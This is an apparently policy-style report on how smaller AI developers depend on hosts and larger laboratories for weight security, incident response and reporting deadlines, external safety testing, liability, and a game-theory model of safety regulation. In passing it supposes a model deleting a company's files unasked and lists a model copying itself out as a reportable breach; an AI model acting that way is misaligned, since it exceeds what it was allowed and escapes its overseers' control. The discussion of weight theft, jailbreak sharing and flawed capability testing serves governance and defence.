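The host's employees are a risk that a company with its own machines would not have. The code may well require background checks for the host's technicians. The example company cannot vet them itself, so the contract should require the host to do it. Confidential computing also helps, because it reduces the number of technicians who could reach the weights.

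Few smaller developers could afford $180 million for chips, so for most the practical choice is which host to use. A developer could use two hosts in case one stopped serving it, but keeping a usable copy of the weights at each would give thieves a second place to steal them from. Keeping the second copy encrypted until it was needed, with the key stored elsewhere, would be safer.

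## Can incident response be shared?

Even a well-guarded host may discover that someone is copying a smaller developer's model weights. In other emergencies, one of the developer's customers might use the model to attack a hospital's network, or the model might delete a company's files without anyone asking it to. The developer would have only hours to respond, and it would need the host's help because the model runs on the host's machines.

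The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes incident response from reporting and information sharing. Response means containing an incident and recovering from it, reporting means formally notifying an authority, and information sharing is a continuing exchange of warnings. The difference matters in a contract because a company could report a theft correctly without having tried to stop it. According to the brief, the affected developer's technical, legal and security teams mainly lead the response, with support from outside lawyers, forensic specialists or government agencies.

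### Who can do what

The table divides a response into five stages. The division of labour is an interpretation, and it assumes that the developer rents its compute.

| Stage | Host | Larger laboratory | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Watch traffic, logins and machines | Supply filters that recognise misuse | Read complaints and answer alarms |
| Deciding | Follow instructions agreed in advance | Advise on how dangerous the behaviour is | Choose whether to restrict or withdraw the model |
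| Containing | Cut connections or power | Supply better filters or a substitute model | Suspend users, remove features and warn customers |
| Investigating | Supply logs from its machines | Help to reproduce what the model did | Explain why the safeguards failed |
| Reporting | Supply times and technical facts | Comment on the draft | Decide what to report and file it |

Detection benefits most from sharing because it needs someone on duty at all hours. One specialist on each of three daily shifts, at the $1,500 a day assumed earlier for the example company, would cost about $1.6 million a year, nearly as much as the company's whole budget for testing its model. If ten developers shared these specialists, each would pay about $164,000 a year.

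But if confidential computing stops the host from reading what users type, the host may notice a stolen login and still miss a customer with a valid account who is asking about nerve agents. The developer could run a larger laboratory's misuse filter inside the protected area and send only the alarms to the shared desk. The developer's engineers would have to help set those alarms, since ten thousand requests for code would be normal for a coding assistant but suspicious for a model that drafts contracts.

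The person at the desk also needs permission to act. With a turnover of EUR 20 million, the example company loses about EUR 2,300 in sales for every hour its model is offline, so it can afford to let the host cut a suspicious connection for an hour on fairly weak evidence. Its customers might lose much more, so the developer should limit advance permission to short, reversible steps and have an executive approve anything that would cut off every customer for longer.

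### Restricting or withdrawing a model

Switching a model off is only the most drastic way to contain an incident. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, describe five kinds of restriction that a developer can place on a model after release:

- It can block certain users, or keep serving only those on an approved list.
- It can cap the number of requests, users or applications.
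- It can filter outputs, stop customers from fine-tuning the model or limit how far the model acts on its own.
- It can forbid high-stakes uses or cut off tools such as web browsing.
- It can shut the model down, by taking it off the market, disconnecting the machines or deleting it.

In one of their invented cases, a company raises its hourly limit on customer requests. This makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and some of them start stealing trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers in areas such as emergency services and energy. It then spends several months identifying the attackers and adding protections before raising the limit again.

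The host can disconnect machines, but it usually can't tell one of the developer's customers from another. If the developer sells its model through a cloud company's own catalogue, the cloud company probably holds the customer accounts and has to do any blocking. The developer should find out which company controls each restriction before an incident occurs. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend that developers write these restrictions into their customer contracts, so that nobody can treat an emergency limit as a breach.

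Rolling back to an earlier version can keep customers working while engineers repair the new one. It doesn't help if the old version has the same fault, and O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer may have to withdraw several versions when it isn't sure which ones are affected. The example company has no earlier version of its first large model to roll back to. It could arrange for a larger provider's model to take over during an outage, although some customers might then stay with the provider.

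All these measures depend on the developer controlling the servers that answer requests, so none of them affects a downloaded or stolen copy of the weights running on someone else's computer. The developer can withdraw the licence for a downloaded copy, but that has no technical effect on it. The developer can also publish a repaired version, but users don't have to install it. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models from their framework because the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for them.

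A developer in that position can still slow further copying by asking download sites to remove the files, and it can warn the people most likely to be attacked. Other companies may have to respond too. O'Brien and colleagues also imagine a case in which criminals use a leaked model to write prompts that defeat a second company's filters. In that case, the second company takes its model offline, obtains a copy of the leaked one and uses it to train better defences.

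### How soon the authority must know

Under the EU code, which Zacherl reproduces, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm to which the model directly or indirectly led:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

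The reporting deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The deadline is shorter for a theft than for a death, presumably because an authority may still be able to limit the damage from a theft, while connecting a death to a model can take longer.

The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement. In it, the developer also describes its response and recommends what the authorities should do. The developer may state that it doesn't yet know some of this. It must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. Only the final report has to include the root cause and any related pattern of near misses. This order is sensible because deadlines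 that assume a finished investigation lead to unreliable reports, as the Frontier Model Forum warns.

It is unclear when a theft of model weights counts as resolved. The developer might fix the vulnerability within a day, but the thief might keep the copy for years. A cautious developer would agree on an end point with the AI Office instead of choosing one itself.

The American deadlines differ in length and in what they cover. *California SB 53* (2025) gives frontier developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a theft harmed no one, the developer would have to report it to EU regulators within five days but might never have to report it to California. The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced,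 would close that gap for models above its compute threshold.

New York's deadline will be much shorter. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a frontier developer will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's. The law covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

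New York's governor wrote in her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), that a developer reporting on a model modified by an unaffiliated company could describe the limits of its own knowledge. Section 1422 does not state this allowance, so the original developer should not rely on it and should arrange to get incident information from large modifiers.

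### When the host knows first

All these periods start when the developer learns of an incident, which can delay reporting when another company monitors the machines. Suppose the example company's host detects a theft of weights at noon on Monday, and its contract gives it 72 hours to notify the developer. If the host does so on Thursday at the deadline, the code's five days begin then. The AI Office may not hear of the theft until the following Tuesday, eight days after the host detected it, even though neither company has missed a deadline.

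The table shows the longest delay between the host's discovery and the first report. It includes the state rules for developers whose models are larger than the example company's.

| Rule | Deadline once the developer knows | Total with 72-hour notice | Total with 4-hour notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, critical infrastructure | 2 days | 5 days | 2 days 4 hours |
| EU code, serious cyber breach | 5 days | 8 days | 5 days 4 hours |
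| New York, critical safety incident | 3 days | 6 days | 3 days 4 hours |
| California, critical safety incident | 15 days | 18 days | 15 days 4 hours |
| Either state, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 day | 4 days | 1 day 4 hours |

A long notice period in a contract does the most damage when the legal deadline is short. A 72-hour notice period adds a fifth to California's 15-day deadline, but it quadruples the 24-hour deadline that applies when someone's life is in danger. A chain of suppliers can add further delay. If the host rents its building from a company that also has 72 hours to give notice, the report of a theft could arrive on day 11.

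An authority might object that a developer that pays a host to watch for intruders should count as knowing what the host knows. The code doesn't settle this. A developer would be unwise to rely on the reading that favors it, especially if it had accepted slow notice from the host when faster notice was available.

The delay also gives the thief more time. Under the traffic cap described earlier, a thief would need about 12 days to remove a compressed copy of the example company's weights. If the host noticed on day 9 and then used its full 72 hours without blocking anything, the thief would finish. If the host called the developer within four hours and the developer had the connection cut at once, about a fifth of the weights would still be missing and the copy probably wouldn't work. Without the cap, the theft could be over within an hour, so only an automatic block would be fast enough.

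A good notice clause would therefore include these terms:

- The host blocks a suspicious transfer first and tells the developer afterwards.
- The notice period starts when the host has reasonable grounds for suspicion, even if it has confirmed nothing.
- The clause lists events that the host can see, such as a large transfer to an unknown address or someone switching off the logs. A host can't tell whether an encrypted file holds weights or holiday photographs.
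- The host telephones a named person at the developer, or a deputy, within four hours. This uses up only a twelfth of the code's shortest deadline.
- Within 24 hours the host supplies the times, accounts and machines involved, and it sends further facts as it finds them.
- The host saves all relevant logs at once and gives the developer copies, which the developer keeps for at least five years, as the code requires.
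- The developer may pass everything to the authorities, and the host's own suppliers accept the same terms.

Saving the logs is urgent because they often disappear. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary of Commission guidance by the law firm act legal, explains that the warning signs of an incident are often scattered and may have been overwritten before the company learns of it. If the intruder came in through the host's software, the host would be investigating its own mistake, so the developer should have the right to bring in a separate forensic firm.

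If a large host refuses to change its standard terms for a small customer, the developer can have the host's logs copied to its own account as they are written and set its own alarms on them. It would then learn of anything visible in those logs without waiting for the host to notify it. But it would need someone to answer the alarms, so it would still have to pay for the night shift.

### Warnings from other companies

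A developer can respond faster if it hears about an attack before the attack reaches its model. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats such as groups trying to steal weights, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving filters or preparing for incidents. The forum says it designed the scheme to comply with antitrust law.

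Members have since exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The forum reports that this led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it was assessing its own scheme.

Smaller developers mostly can't join. The pilot covered Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires a company to show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The example company, with one model and 60 staff, would struggle to show this. The forum plans to include other frontier companies and to distribute safety tools more widely, so smaller developers may eventually receive the tools but not the early warnings.

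The US government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse, launched in July 2026, may be more open. It is voluntary and brings together AI developers and critical infrastructure operators. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that it includes developers of open-source models. But the White House declined to name the participants (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*), so outsiders can't tell whether they include small AI developers.

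Gold Eagle checks reports of software flaws found by AI models, removes duplicates, and helps get the flaws repaired, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. A smaller developer could use those repairs to protect its servers, but it shouldn't expect Gold Eagle's help when its own model misbehaves.

Banks and energy companies have information sharing and analysis centres, where members exchange warnings about attacks on their industry. The Trump administration proposed one for AI in its July 2025 action plan. A smaller developer should check who may join and what membership costs before including such a centre in its emergency plan. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August 2026 report that urged the government to formally designate AI as critical infrastructure, which would bring access to federal services and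 tools.

A warning can also create a legal duty. If another company tells the example company that criminals are using its model in an attack, the code's reporting period may start that day. A developer might therefore prefer not to receive such warnings. In its brief, the forum warns that companies will also share less if taking part exposes them to reporting requirements. Regulators can't easily remove the incentive to avoid warnings without also excusing developers that ignore credible ones.

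### What the oil industry does

American law has long allowed oil companies to prepare for emergencies with another organisation's equipment. After the Exxon Valdez tanker spill in 1989, Congress required the operators of tankers and many oil facilities to plan for a worst-case spill. As the rules are usually described, an operator doesn't need its own boats and floating barriers if it has a contract with a response organisation that has them. The operator remains responsible for any spill.

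The Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010 exposed a gap in this system, because nobody had equipment ready to cap a leaking well on the deep seabed. Several large oil companies then founded the Marine Well Containment Company to keep such equipment available, and a group of mostly smaller operators made a similar arrangement, now called HWCG. Operators that founded neither can generally get access by joining or paying. Because the terms of access matter, the current federal rules and the two companies' contracts are a good place to start for anyone who wants to copy these schemes.

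The precedents show that one company can have a legal duty while another owns the means of meeting it. They also suggest that small companies can benefit from a shared service without founding it. But AI incidents differ from oil spills in ways that make incident response harder to share.

Stolen model weights are harder to contain than an oil spill. A thief can copy the weights in an hour and send them to ten countries, and by then there is no ongoing leak to stop. An oil spill spreads, but it stays in one part of the sea, where responders can surround it. Deepwater Horizon leaked for 87 days, and capping the well was still worthwhile at the end of that time.

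Oil spill responders can test their equipment before a spill, and the same barriers work on different companies' oil. By contrast, a shared AI response team would have to prepare separately for each client, because a filter that catches dangerous answers from one model may miss them in another.

Several clients may also need help at once. If ten developers each had one week-long emergency a year, at random times, a developer calling the shared team would find it already busy about one time in six, which may be tolerable. But if all ten used the same host, a flaw in its software could lead them all to call on the same morning, so the contract should specify whom the team helps first.

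The developer and its host can at least rehearse the parts of incident response that don't depend on a particular attack. They could stage a fake theft at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, using a large file of random numbers in place of the weights, and measure how long it takes for someone to block the transfer and for the right executive to answer the phone.

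## Who is liable when a shared arrangement fails, and does sharing weaken each side's effort?

Suppose the example company pays a large laboratory to test whether its new model could help criminals break into computer networks. A fault in the laboratory's software ends the model's longer attempts early, so the model scores low and the company releases it. Four months later, a criminal group uses the model to shut down a hospital's systems. Two patients suffer lasting injuries, and the hospital loses weeks of income.

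The European Commission may fine the company, and the patients and the hospital may sue the company, the laboratory or both. The two companies will then argue over how much each should pay, under a contract that the laboratory's lawyers probably drafted. A company that expects to avoid paying most of the total also has less reason to test carefully, so these rules affect the quality of the work before anyone is hurt.

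### The Commission's fine

Under the AI Act, the European Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*, text as of 27 July 2026). The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026, according to its guidance for providers.

For a small company the fixed amount matters far more than the percentage:

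| Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| EUR 20 million (the example company) | EUR 15 million | 75% |
| EUR 100 million | EUR 15 million | 15% |
| EUR 500 million | EUR 15 million | 3% |
| EUR 5 billion | EUR 150 million | 3% |

For most other breaches, Article 99 of the AI Act caps an SME's fine at the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount. That rule would limit the example company's fine to EUR 600,000, but Article 101 has no such rule. The Commission must still consider proportionality, the gravity and length of the breach, and any commitments the company made under the code. It would probably not fine a cooperative company of 60 people three-quarters of a year's turnover, but Article 101 does not rule that out.

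The maximum fine could be higher if a larger provider owned the developer. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, a law firm's guide, describes the 3% as a share of the whole group's turnover. If a cloud company with a turnover of EUR 200 billion controlled the example company, the maximum would rise from EUR 15 million to EUR 6 billion.

The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Failing to detect an ability doesn't prove negligence, because even good tests miss things. The Commission would probably ask what the company did with the laboratory's report. If the transcripts showed dozens of attempts stopping halfway and nobody at the company had read them, the company would have a weak defence.

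It is less clear whether the laboratory's own carelessness counts against a company that did read them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar question in a 2023 data protection case about a Lithuanian coronavirus app. It held that an authority can fine an organisation for what a contractor does with personal data on its behalf, unless the contractor acted for its own purposes or in a way the organisation could not reasonably have agreed to. Data protection fines also require intention or negligence, so the court might treat a hired tester the same way.

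Article 101 also allows fines for incorrect or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information. A company that copied the laboratory's wrong scores into its answer could be fined for the answer as well, if it should have noticed the error. The laboratory could not be fined in this way for its work on someone else's model, even though it is probably a model provider itself.

The European Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply before imposing a fine. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A Commission implementing regulation sets out how these proceedings open and close, and how independent experts may evaluate a model for the Commission. In this case, the experts could repeat the hacking test with working software, which would show how much the laboratory had missed.

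### Claims against the developer

A fine goes to the government, so the patients would have to bring their own claims. In the EU they could use the revised Product Liability Directive. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. As lawyers usually summarise it, the patients would have to show that the product was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product unless it is free and open-source software supplied outside any business. National versions may differ, so a developer should check the law in each country where it sells.

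The patients would struggle most to persuade a court that a model is defective because criminals could misuse it. It could help them if the company had broken Article 55 of the AI Act, because courts must presume a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm suffered. Nobody yet knows whether courts will treat Article 55 as such a rule. The criminals' part in the attack would not reduce the company's liability, but the company could still argue that they would have succeeded with a different model.

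In most countries the company could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given what science knew at the time. This defence would fail here if a working copy of the laboratory's software would have found the ability. Hiring a respected laboratory would not help, because the outcome does not depend on whether the company was careless.

The hospital could not use the directive to recover its lost income, because the directive compensates individuals for injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of private data. The hospital would have to bring a claim under national law, where the rules on purely financial losses vary widely.

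Under the directive, the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and an injured person can claim the full amount from either. A component can be software, or a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. A larger provider is therefore probably a component maker if the product uses a modified version of its model. A provider that runs a misuse filter on every request might be one too. A laboratory that tests the model and sends a report has probably not supplied a component, so the patients would have to prove under national law that it was careless. The Commission proposed common EU rules for such claims in the AI Liability Directive, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

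The Product Liability Directive makes one concession to small software companies. A manufacturer that has paid compensation can normally recover part of it from whoever made the faulty component. If the component is software from a company with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most EUR 10 million, the manufacturer can agree by contract to waive this right. The example company is too large to benefit. The concession also suits small companies that supply big manufacturers, but in most access arrangements the small company is the customer.

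In the United States, the patients would normally sue for negligence or under a state's product liability law, but courts have not settled whether a model counts as a product. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to answer that question. It would let people sue AI developers in federal court for careless design or inadequate warnings, and would restrict contract terms that limit a developer's liability. The bill lapses in early January unless Congress passes it, and Durbin is retiring, so Hawley would need a new partner to reintroduce it. Senator Marsha Blackburn announced a broader framework in December 2025 that includes a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, which might not help the patients because they never used the model.

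### Claims against the tester

American courts have a general rule for people who do safety work for somebody else. Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of common law principles that many state courts follow, applies to anyone who takes on a service that they should recognise as necessary to protect others. If they do it carelessly, they may be liable to an outsider for physical harm in any of these situations:

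- Their carelessness increased the risk.
- They had taken over a duty that their client owed to the outsider.
- The harm happened because their client or the outsider relied on their work.

Reliance would be the patients' best argument, because the laboratory's faulty test did not make the model more dangerous and the company kept the decision about release. If the company had written in its own records that it would hold back any model above a certain score, the patients could show that an accurate test would have stopped the release. They would still have to prove that the fault was careless by the standards of competent testers. The hospital would again find it difficult to recover its lost income, because section 324A concerns physical harm.

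In 1967, a federal court in Delaware applied this reasoning to a product tester in *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corp*. A fire extinguisher had exploded, and the injured man sued Underwriters' Laboratories, which had approved the design. The court let the claim go ahead, although the tester had neither made nor sold the extinguisher.

European courts considered the same problem after a breast implant scandal. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, secretly filled its implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved PIP's quality system and regularly inspected the company without discovering this. PIP went into liquidation in 2010, so patients had little to gain by suing it, and many sued the certifier instead.

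Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued the certifier TÜV Rheinland for EUR 40,000 over her implants. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, decided in 2017, the Court of Justice held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine the implants or read the manufacturer's business records, but had to act if it saw evidence that the implants might break the rules. The court left it to national law to decide whether patients could claim compensation, and Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim a few months later. In France, however, the Paris appeal court held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

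A laboratory that tests AI models has a weaker excuse than TÜV Rheinland had. PIP hid the silicone from TÜV Rheinland's inspectors, while the laboratory ran the faulty software itself and held the transcripts that showed the problem. But no EU law yet gives AI testers the defined public role that medical device certifiers have, so a court might find that the laboratory owed its duties only to the client that hired it.

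### How contracts and insurance move the loss

Standard terms shift much of the cost back to the customer. Cloud and AI companies commonly limit their liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and AWS's customer agreement has long contained such a cap. These contracts usually also exclude liability for lost profits and disclaim any promise that the service is free of errors. Many require the customer to indemnify the provider, which means paying if outsiders sue the provider over what the customer has built. Several AI companies offer an indemnity in return, but mainly for copyright claims.

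A larger provider that tests another company's model would probably start from similar terms. The cap would affect only how the two companies divide any compensation they owe. It would not bind the patients, because they never signed the contract and the Product Liability Directive forbids companies to limit their liability to injured people by contract.

Suppose a court awards $50 million, holds each company liable for the whole sum, and decides that the example company should bear 70% of it. The laboratory's fee was $600,000, the cost of external testing in the earlier budget.

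| Situation | Developer pays | Laboratory pays |
|---|---|---|
| No special contract terms | $35 million | $15 million |
| The contract caps the laboratory's share at its fee | $49.4 million | $0.6 million |
| The developer also indemnifies the laboratory | $50 million | Nothing |
| Any of these terms, but the developer has only $10 million | $10 million | $40 million |

The last line is the most realistic for a company with a turnover of EUR 20 million. An indemnity from a bankrupt company is worthless, so the larger provider's contract protects it against modest claims but not in a disaster. Some American states limit each defendant's liability to its own share. There, the laboratory would pay $15 million and the victims would not recover the rest.

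The 70% is also a guess. In the Irregular incidents, the contractor and its clients each contributed to the failure, and a court would have to decide how much each side contributed here too. The developer could improve its position by keeping a dated record of what it told the laboratory about the product and which faults it asked it to check for.

Insurance could fill part of the gap, but the usual policies fit this case badly. General liability insurance covers injuries to outsiders, though since January 2026 American insurers have been able to exclude harm from generative AI by adding standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms. Professional liability insurance covers mistakes in services such as testing, but often excludes bodily injury. Cyber insurance mainly covers attacks on the policyholder's own systems, so it would help the hospital more than the company whose model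 the criminals used. Many policies also exclude biological and chemical attacks. In many countries, insurers cannot lawfully pay a regulator's fine.

The timing of a claim can also leave it uninsured. Professional policies usually cover claims that arrive while the policy is in force, regardless of when the mistake happened. If the patients sued two years after the test and the laboratory had since let its policy lapse, the laboratory's insurer would owe nothing. Before signing the testing contract, the developer should describe this kind of failure to its own insurer and get a written answer on whether the policy would cover it. It should also ask the laboratory for proof of cover and a promise to keep that cover for several years.

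### Why limited liability can weaken testing

Imagine that three specialists could spend another 20 days on the hacking test. At $2,500 a day each, this would cost $150,000. Suppose that it would reduce the chance of the $50 million disaster from 1% to 0.5%. On average the extra work would save $250,000, so it is clearly worth doing. But neither company will pay for it voluntarily if it considers only its own losses:

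| Who is deciding | Most it could lose | Average saving from the extra work | Worth $150,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts everybody's losses | $50 million | $250,000 | Yes |
| The developer, with $10 million to lose | $10 million | $50,000 | No |
| The laboratory, if only its client can sue it | $0.6 million | $3,000 | No |
| The laboratory, if the victims can also sue it | $40 million | $200,000 | Yes |

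The developer underinvests because bankruptcy limits what it can lose, which economists call being judgment-proof. It would also underinvest if it did all the testing itself. Buying the test worsens the underinvestment only if the developer relaxes its own checks while the contract protects the laboratory. The calculation leaves out reputation, which matters a good deal to a large laboratory that sells its own models.

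Letting victims sue the laboratory would correct its incentive but might reduce the supply of testers. With a 1% chance of paying $40 million, the laboratory would have an expected loss of $400,000, two-thirds of its fee, so it would have to charge much more or turn the work down. A more precise contract can solve part of the problem without a lawsuit. If the developer specifies how many attempts the model gets and how the laboratory must investigate attempts that stop early, the laboratory has to do that work regardless of its liability. This still requires a developer that is willing to pay for those terms.

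### When two companies build safety into one product

A downstream modifier shares more with a larger provider than a testing contract. Both companies work on the same model, one after the other, and each can leave safety work to the other. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, built a mathematical model of this relationship. The company that makes the original model is the "generalist" and the one that adapts it, for hospitals or law firms perhaps, is the "specialist". They act in this order:

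1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The companies agree on how to split the revenue, or take a fixed split as given.
3. The generalist chooses how much performance and safety to build into the model, or drops out.
4. The specialist adds more of either, or drops out. If either company drops out, there is no product and neither earns anything.
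5. The companies sell the product and share the revenue.

The paper's first version also contains a simpler game with safety alone. β₀ is the level of safety that the generalist reaches, β₁ is the final level after the specialist's work, r is the revenue from each unit of final safety, and δ is the generalist's share of it. The numbers c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. The two companies' profits are:

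generalist's profit = δ r β₁ − c₀ β₀²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ) r β₁ − c₁ (β₁ − β₀)²

Because of the squares, each extra unit of safety costs more than the one before. A company therefore stops where the next bit of safety would cost as much as it earns. Without any regulation:

generalist's contribution = δ r ÷ 2c₀

specialist's contribution = (1 − δ) r ÷ 2c₁

If r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the companies share revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 and the final safety level is 0.50.

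Suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, slightly less than the companies already achieve. If the generalist contributes nothing, the specialist must supply the full 0.49. This costs it 0.240 and earns it 0.245, so it barely stays in business. The generalist saves its entire cost of 0.0625 and loses only 0.005 in revenue, so it stops working on safety. Without the rule, stopping would have left it worse off, because the specialist would have added only its usual 0.25.

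The table applies the same equations to several minimums, with revenue still shared equally. The cases with no minimum and with minimums on both companies match worked examples from Laufer and colleagues.

| Minimum safety level | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
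| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe than it would be with no rule. The reduction is largest at the lower end of that range, where a minimum of 0.38 reduces safety by almost a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because the generalist would lose more revenue than it saved. If the minimum exceeds 2, the companies abandon the product because no version of it can make money for both.

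Negotiating the revenue split does not prevent the problem. In the paper's treatment of the 0.49 case, the companies choose the split that maximizes their combined profit. The generalist then receives about 88% of the revenue and contributes 0.245, but final safety is still only 0.49. On these numbers, the specialist only breaks even.

A strong rule for the specialist alone raises safety to 1, but the generalist contributes only enough to keep the specialist from giving up, and takes all the profit. With minimums for both companies, the product is just as safe and both earn more than they did without regulation.

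They could not reach that result through a simple promise. If both agreed to contribute 0.5 and the generalist kept its word, the specialist could raise its profit from 0.250 to 0.313 by contributing only 0.25. The generalist's profit would then fall to 0.125, below what it earned without any agreement, so it would never make the first contribution. A legal minimum prevents the specialist from contributing less, so the generalist can safely contribute more. Laufer and colleagues call this a commitment device and suggest it may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

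Regulating both companies can still reduce safety if the minimums are too low. With equal revenue shares, a minimum of 0.1 for the generalist and 0.45 for the specialist would reduce final safety to 0.45. In the model, a minimum for the generalist alone never reduces safety, but it can result in less safety than well-chosen minimums for both companies would.

The later version of the paper extends the result to performance and safety together. It proves that, with costs of the same squared form, some weak minimum for the specialist will backfire whenever two conditions hold: both companies would invest in performance and safety without regulation, and performance and safety do not interfere with each other too much. The proof covers cases where work on performance makes safety cheaper, and some where it makes safety more expensive. Laufer and colleagues also solved the game for 105,651 combinations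 of minimums in one example and found a region where regulation reduced safety and one where both companies gained.

### How far the model applies

The result is theoretical, and nobody has measured the effect in the AI industry. Laufer writes in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East, 2026) that the model does not evaluate any existing law or show whether liability, audits or taxes would work best. He compares regulating only specialists to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while leaving their suppliers unregulated.

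The model assumes that safer products earn more money. This is plausible for a medical tool that makes fewer mistakes, but less so for protection against severe misuse. A law firm is unlikely to pay more for drafting software because it refuses to discuss nerve agents. If customers paid nothing for such protection and companies had no other reason to provide it, they would provide none, and a weak minimum standard could not make things worse. But it could lead a provider that already invests in these safeguards to protect its reputation to cut them.

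The model also assumes that everyone can see how safe the product is and that the specialist can only add safety. But fine-tuning can reduce safety, as the later version acknowledges in a footnote. A modifier may then have to repair damage it cannot see. Williams and colleagues consider leaving modification risks to voluntary guidance and clearer liability law, but warn that this may not be enough. They expect original developers to need rules on those risks, and modifiers to need targeted duties if they could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

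EU law does not currently create the situation in which the theoretical model predicts the most trouble. The original developer of a systemic-risk model has the full set of duties whatever its customers do, while most modifiers have none of the duties of model providers. This is closest to a minimum standard that applies only to the generalist, the original developer. The danger would be greater if the original model were below the EU's compute threshold and a customer or sector regulator required the modifier's finished product to meet a safety standard, while the original developer had no similar duty.

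A company that trains its own model and only buys tests is in a different position, because it acts first and the larger provider acts second. The provider usually earns a fixed fee, so it gains nothing directly when the product is safer. Here the earlier calculation about the extra 20 days of testing is a better guide than the theoretical model. A laboratory that owned 30% of the developer would fall in between, because it would share in the revenue as well as run the tests.

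Modifiers may be able to make both companies' commitments binding by contract, without waiting for a regulator. The later version notes that its minimums can also be seen as a more detailed contract than a simple revenue split. A modifier could make part of its payment depend on whether the original model resists an agreed set of attacks, and the larger provider could suspend access if the modified version refused too few dangerous requests. Both would need a test whose results they accepted, and a provider with thousands of customers might not negotiate such terms with a small customer.

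## What does the smaller developer risk by depending on a larger one?

Suppose the laboratory that agreed to test the example company's model is competent, charges a fair price and accepts every sensible contract term. Two weeks before testing is due to begin, it finds a security problem of its own and postpones all outside work. The laboratory hasn't treated the company unfairly, but the company can't launch until the laboratory is ready or the company finds another tester.

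### How a duty becomes a dependence

A developer will find it harder to replace a safety tester than an accountant, because thousands of firms do accounting but only a handful of organisations can run a full set of tests for dangerous abilities. Several of those organisations sell competing models, so once a developer needs their tests to release a model, its competitors have some influence over whether and when it may sell. Without refusing to run the tests, a competitor can ask for three more weeks, and the developer will struggle to tell whether the model needed the extra time or the competitor wanted to launch its own product first.

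Delay hurts a developer commercially because a model's lead over its competitors is short. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models trailed the leading closed American models by just over four months. If a smaller developer's model were two months ahead of the best open-weight model, a six-week delay would use up about 70% of that lead.

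The EU code's exception for developers that can't find a suitable external evaluator reduces the risk of depending on a larger developer, but it doesn't cover services that a model needs every day.

| Service from the larger provider | What happens if it stops | When the developer feels it |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips that run the model | The model goes offline | At once |
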